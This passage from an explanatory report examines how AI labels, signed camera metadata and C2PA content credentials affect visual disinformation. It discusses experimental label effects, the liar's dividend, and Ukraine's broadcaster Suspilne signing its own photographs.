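An AI label can correct only the misleading content that AI made, and nobody has a good current figure for how much that is. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* calls the exact prevalence uncertain. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated around that year's main elections. That figure is two years old, and Meta has an interest in the answer. Generators have become much better and cheaper since, and fact-checkers miss fakes that nobody reports. The share is therefore probably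 higher now, but it would have to be many times higher for most misinformation to be AI-made.

The share determines whether labels help at all. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels made people about 3 points better at rejecting false claims with AI pictures and about 3 points worse at rejecting those with human-made ones. If p is the share of false picture posts that use AI, the overall change is

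3p − 3(1 − p) percentage points

This is positive only if p is more than half. If AI made 10 per cent of the misleading pictures, labels would make people reject false claims about 2.4 points less often. The real harm is probably much smaller, because rare labels should have less influence on how people see everything else. Still, a platform that adds labels and relaxes its other checks could leave its users worse off.

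Signed metadata can expose more kinds of misinformation than an AI label, since a camera's record of the date can reveal an old fire presented as a new one. The Tanzanian digital outlet Chanzo told the 2025 Internet Governance Forum that people recycle out-of-context videos during crises, according to Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology*. The date would help only if a platform displayed it beside the caption, since few viewers would look for it.

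### Real footage dismissed as AI

As people learn that AI can fake any recording, people with something to hide can more easily deny a real one. This benefit is known as the liar's dividend. In September 2025 Donald Trump told reporters that a video of somebody throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press team had already indicated that it was real. He added that he might have to blame AI if something really bad happened. He didn't need any technical tampering to make the claim, but someone who added a forged watermark or a trivial AI edit to a real video could give a denial some apparent technical support.

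Such denials reach people who are already inclined to doubt. Judging by the averages in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, participants accepted only about two in five true claims, with or without labels. The researchers cite an analysis of 67 earlier papers that also found people more likely to doubt accurate news than to believe false news. Even among participants who had seen only correct labels, 67.3 per cent thought that some AI pictures had gone unlabelled, and 48.9 per cent thought that some human-made pictures had been wrongly labelled.

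Wrong labels could make misinformation worse. In *It Works When It Works*, an AI label convinced people that a human had played less part in making a picture, whether or not AI had made it. A mistaken label on real footage of police violence would therefore help a police force that wanted to deny it.

The best answer to a denial is positive evidence that a camera recorded the scene. Someone who filmed it with a phone that signs its recordings could give a journalist the original file, and the denier would have to explain the signature. The journalist can check the signature in that file, but people who see only a recompressed copy on social media have to trust the journalist.

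### What a wartime broadcaster can prove

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has adopted credentials to prove which content is its own. Its head of digital products told the 2025 forum that the broadcaster faces aggressive disinformation campaigns, particularly since Russia's invasion, and that it wants audiences to recognise trustworthy content. Suspilne began in 2026 with a beta version for photographs on its website, and plans to extend it to audio and video. Readers can open a "cr" mark on a picture to see where it came from and how it has been changed.

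Suspilne uses one certificate to sign the record of the photograph's origin and edits, and another, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, to identify itself as the publisher. SSL.com, a certificate authority, supplied both for free. The BBC's international charity, BBC Media Action, paid for two cameras that support the standard and for services that transfer and process the photographs securely.

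This use avoids some of the problems in the experiments. Suspilne knows which photographs it took, so it does not have to guess about anyone else's, and it has good reason to keep its records valid. Another newsroom that doubts a picture attributed to Suspilne can ask for the signed original and compare the two. IPTC reports that Angela Pacienza, executive editor of *The Globe and Mail*, argued at a summit in Toronto in April 2026 that media organisations must take the lead in proving their own material authentic.

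The benefit to ordinary readers is harder to see. The "cr" mark appears on Suspilne's own site, where few people would wonder who published the picture. Readers are more likely to have doubts about a copy on Telegram or Facebook, which has probably lost its provenance record. Suspilne's developer says readers should not need to understand cryptography to know whether an image can be trusted, because transparent algorithms under editorial supervision will check this for them. The algorithms can confirm the source and the edits, but whether a caption is right still depends on Suspilne's editors. Suspilne says it is still working to make the information clear to readers.

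A broadcaster would need far more than two cameras to sign everything it publishes. Kodera, reporting on the Tokyo summit, writes that Adobe Premiere can handle signed video but the specialised programs many newsrooms use for editing cannot. He advises broadcasters to check what their content management systems preserve, require C2PA support when they buy equipment, and measure how many credentials survive their own workflow. That last figure matters for exposing impostors, because as long as much of Suspilne's genuine material has no credential, an unsigned clip with its logo could be a forgery or footage its crews filmed with another camera.
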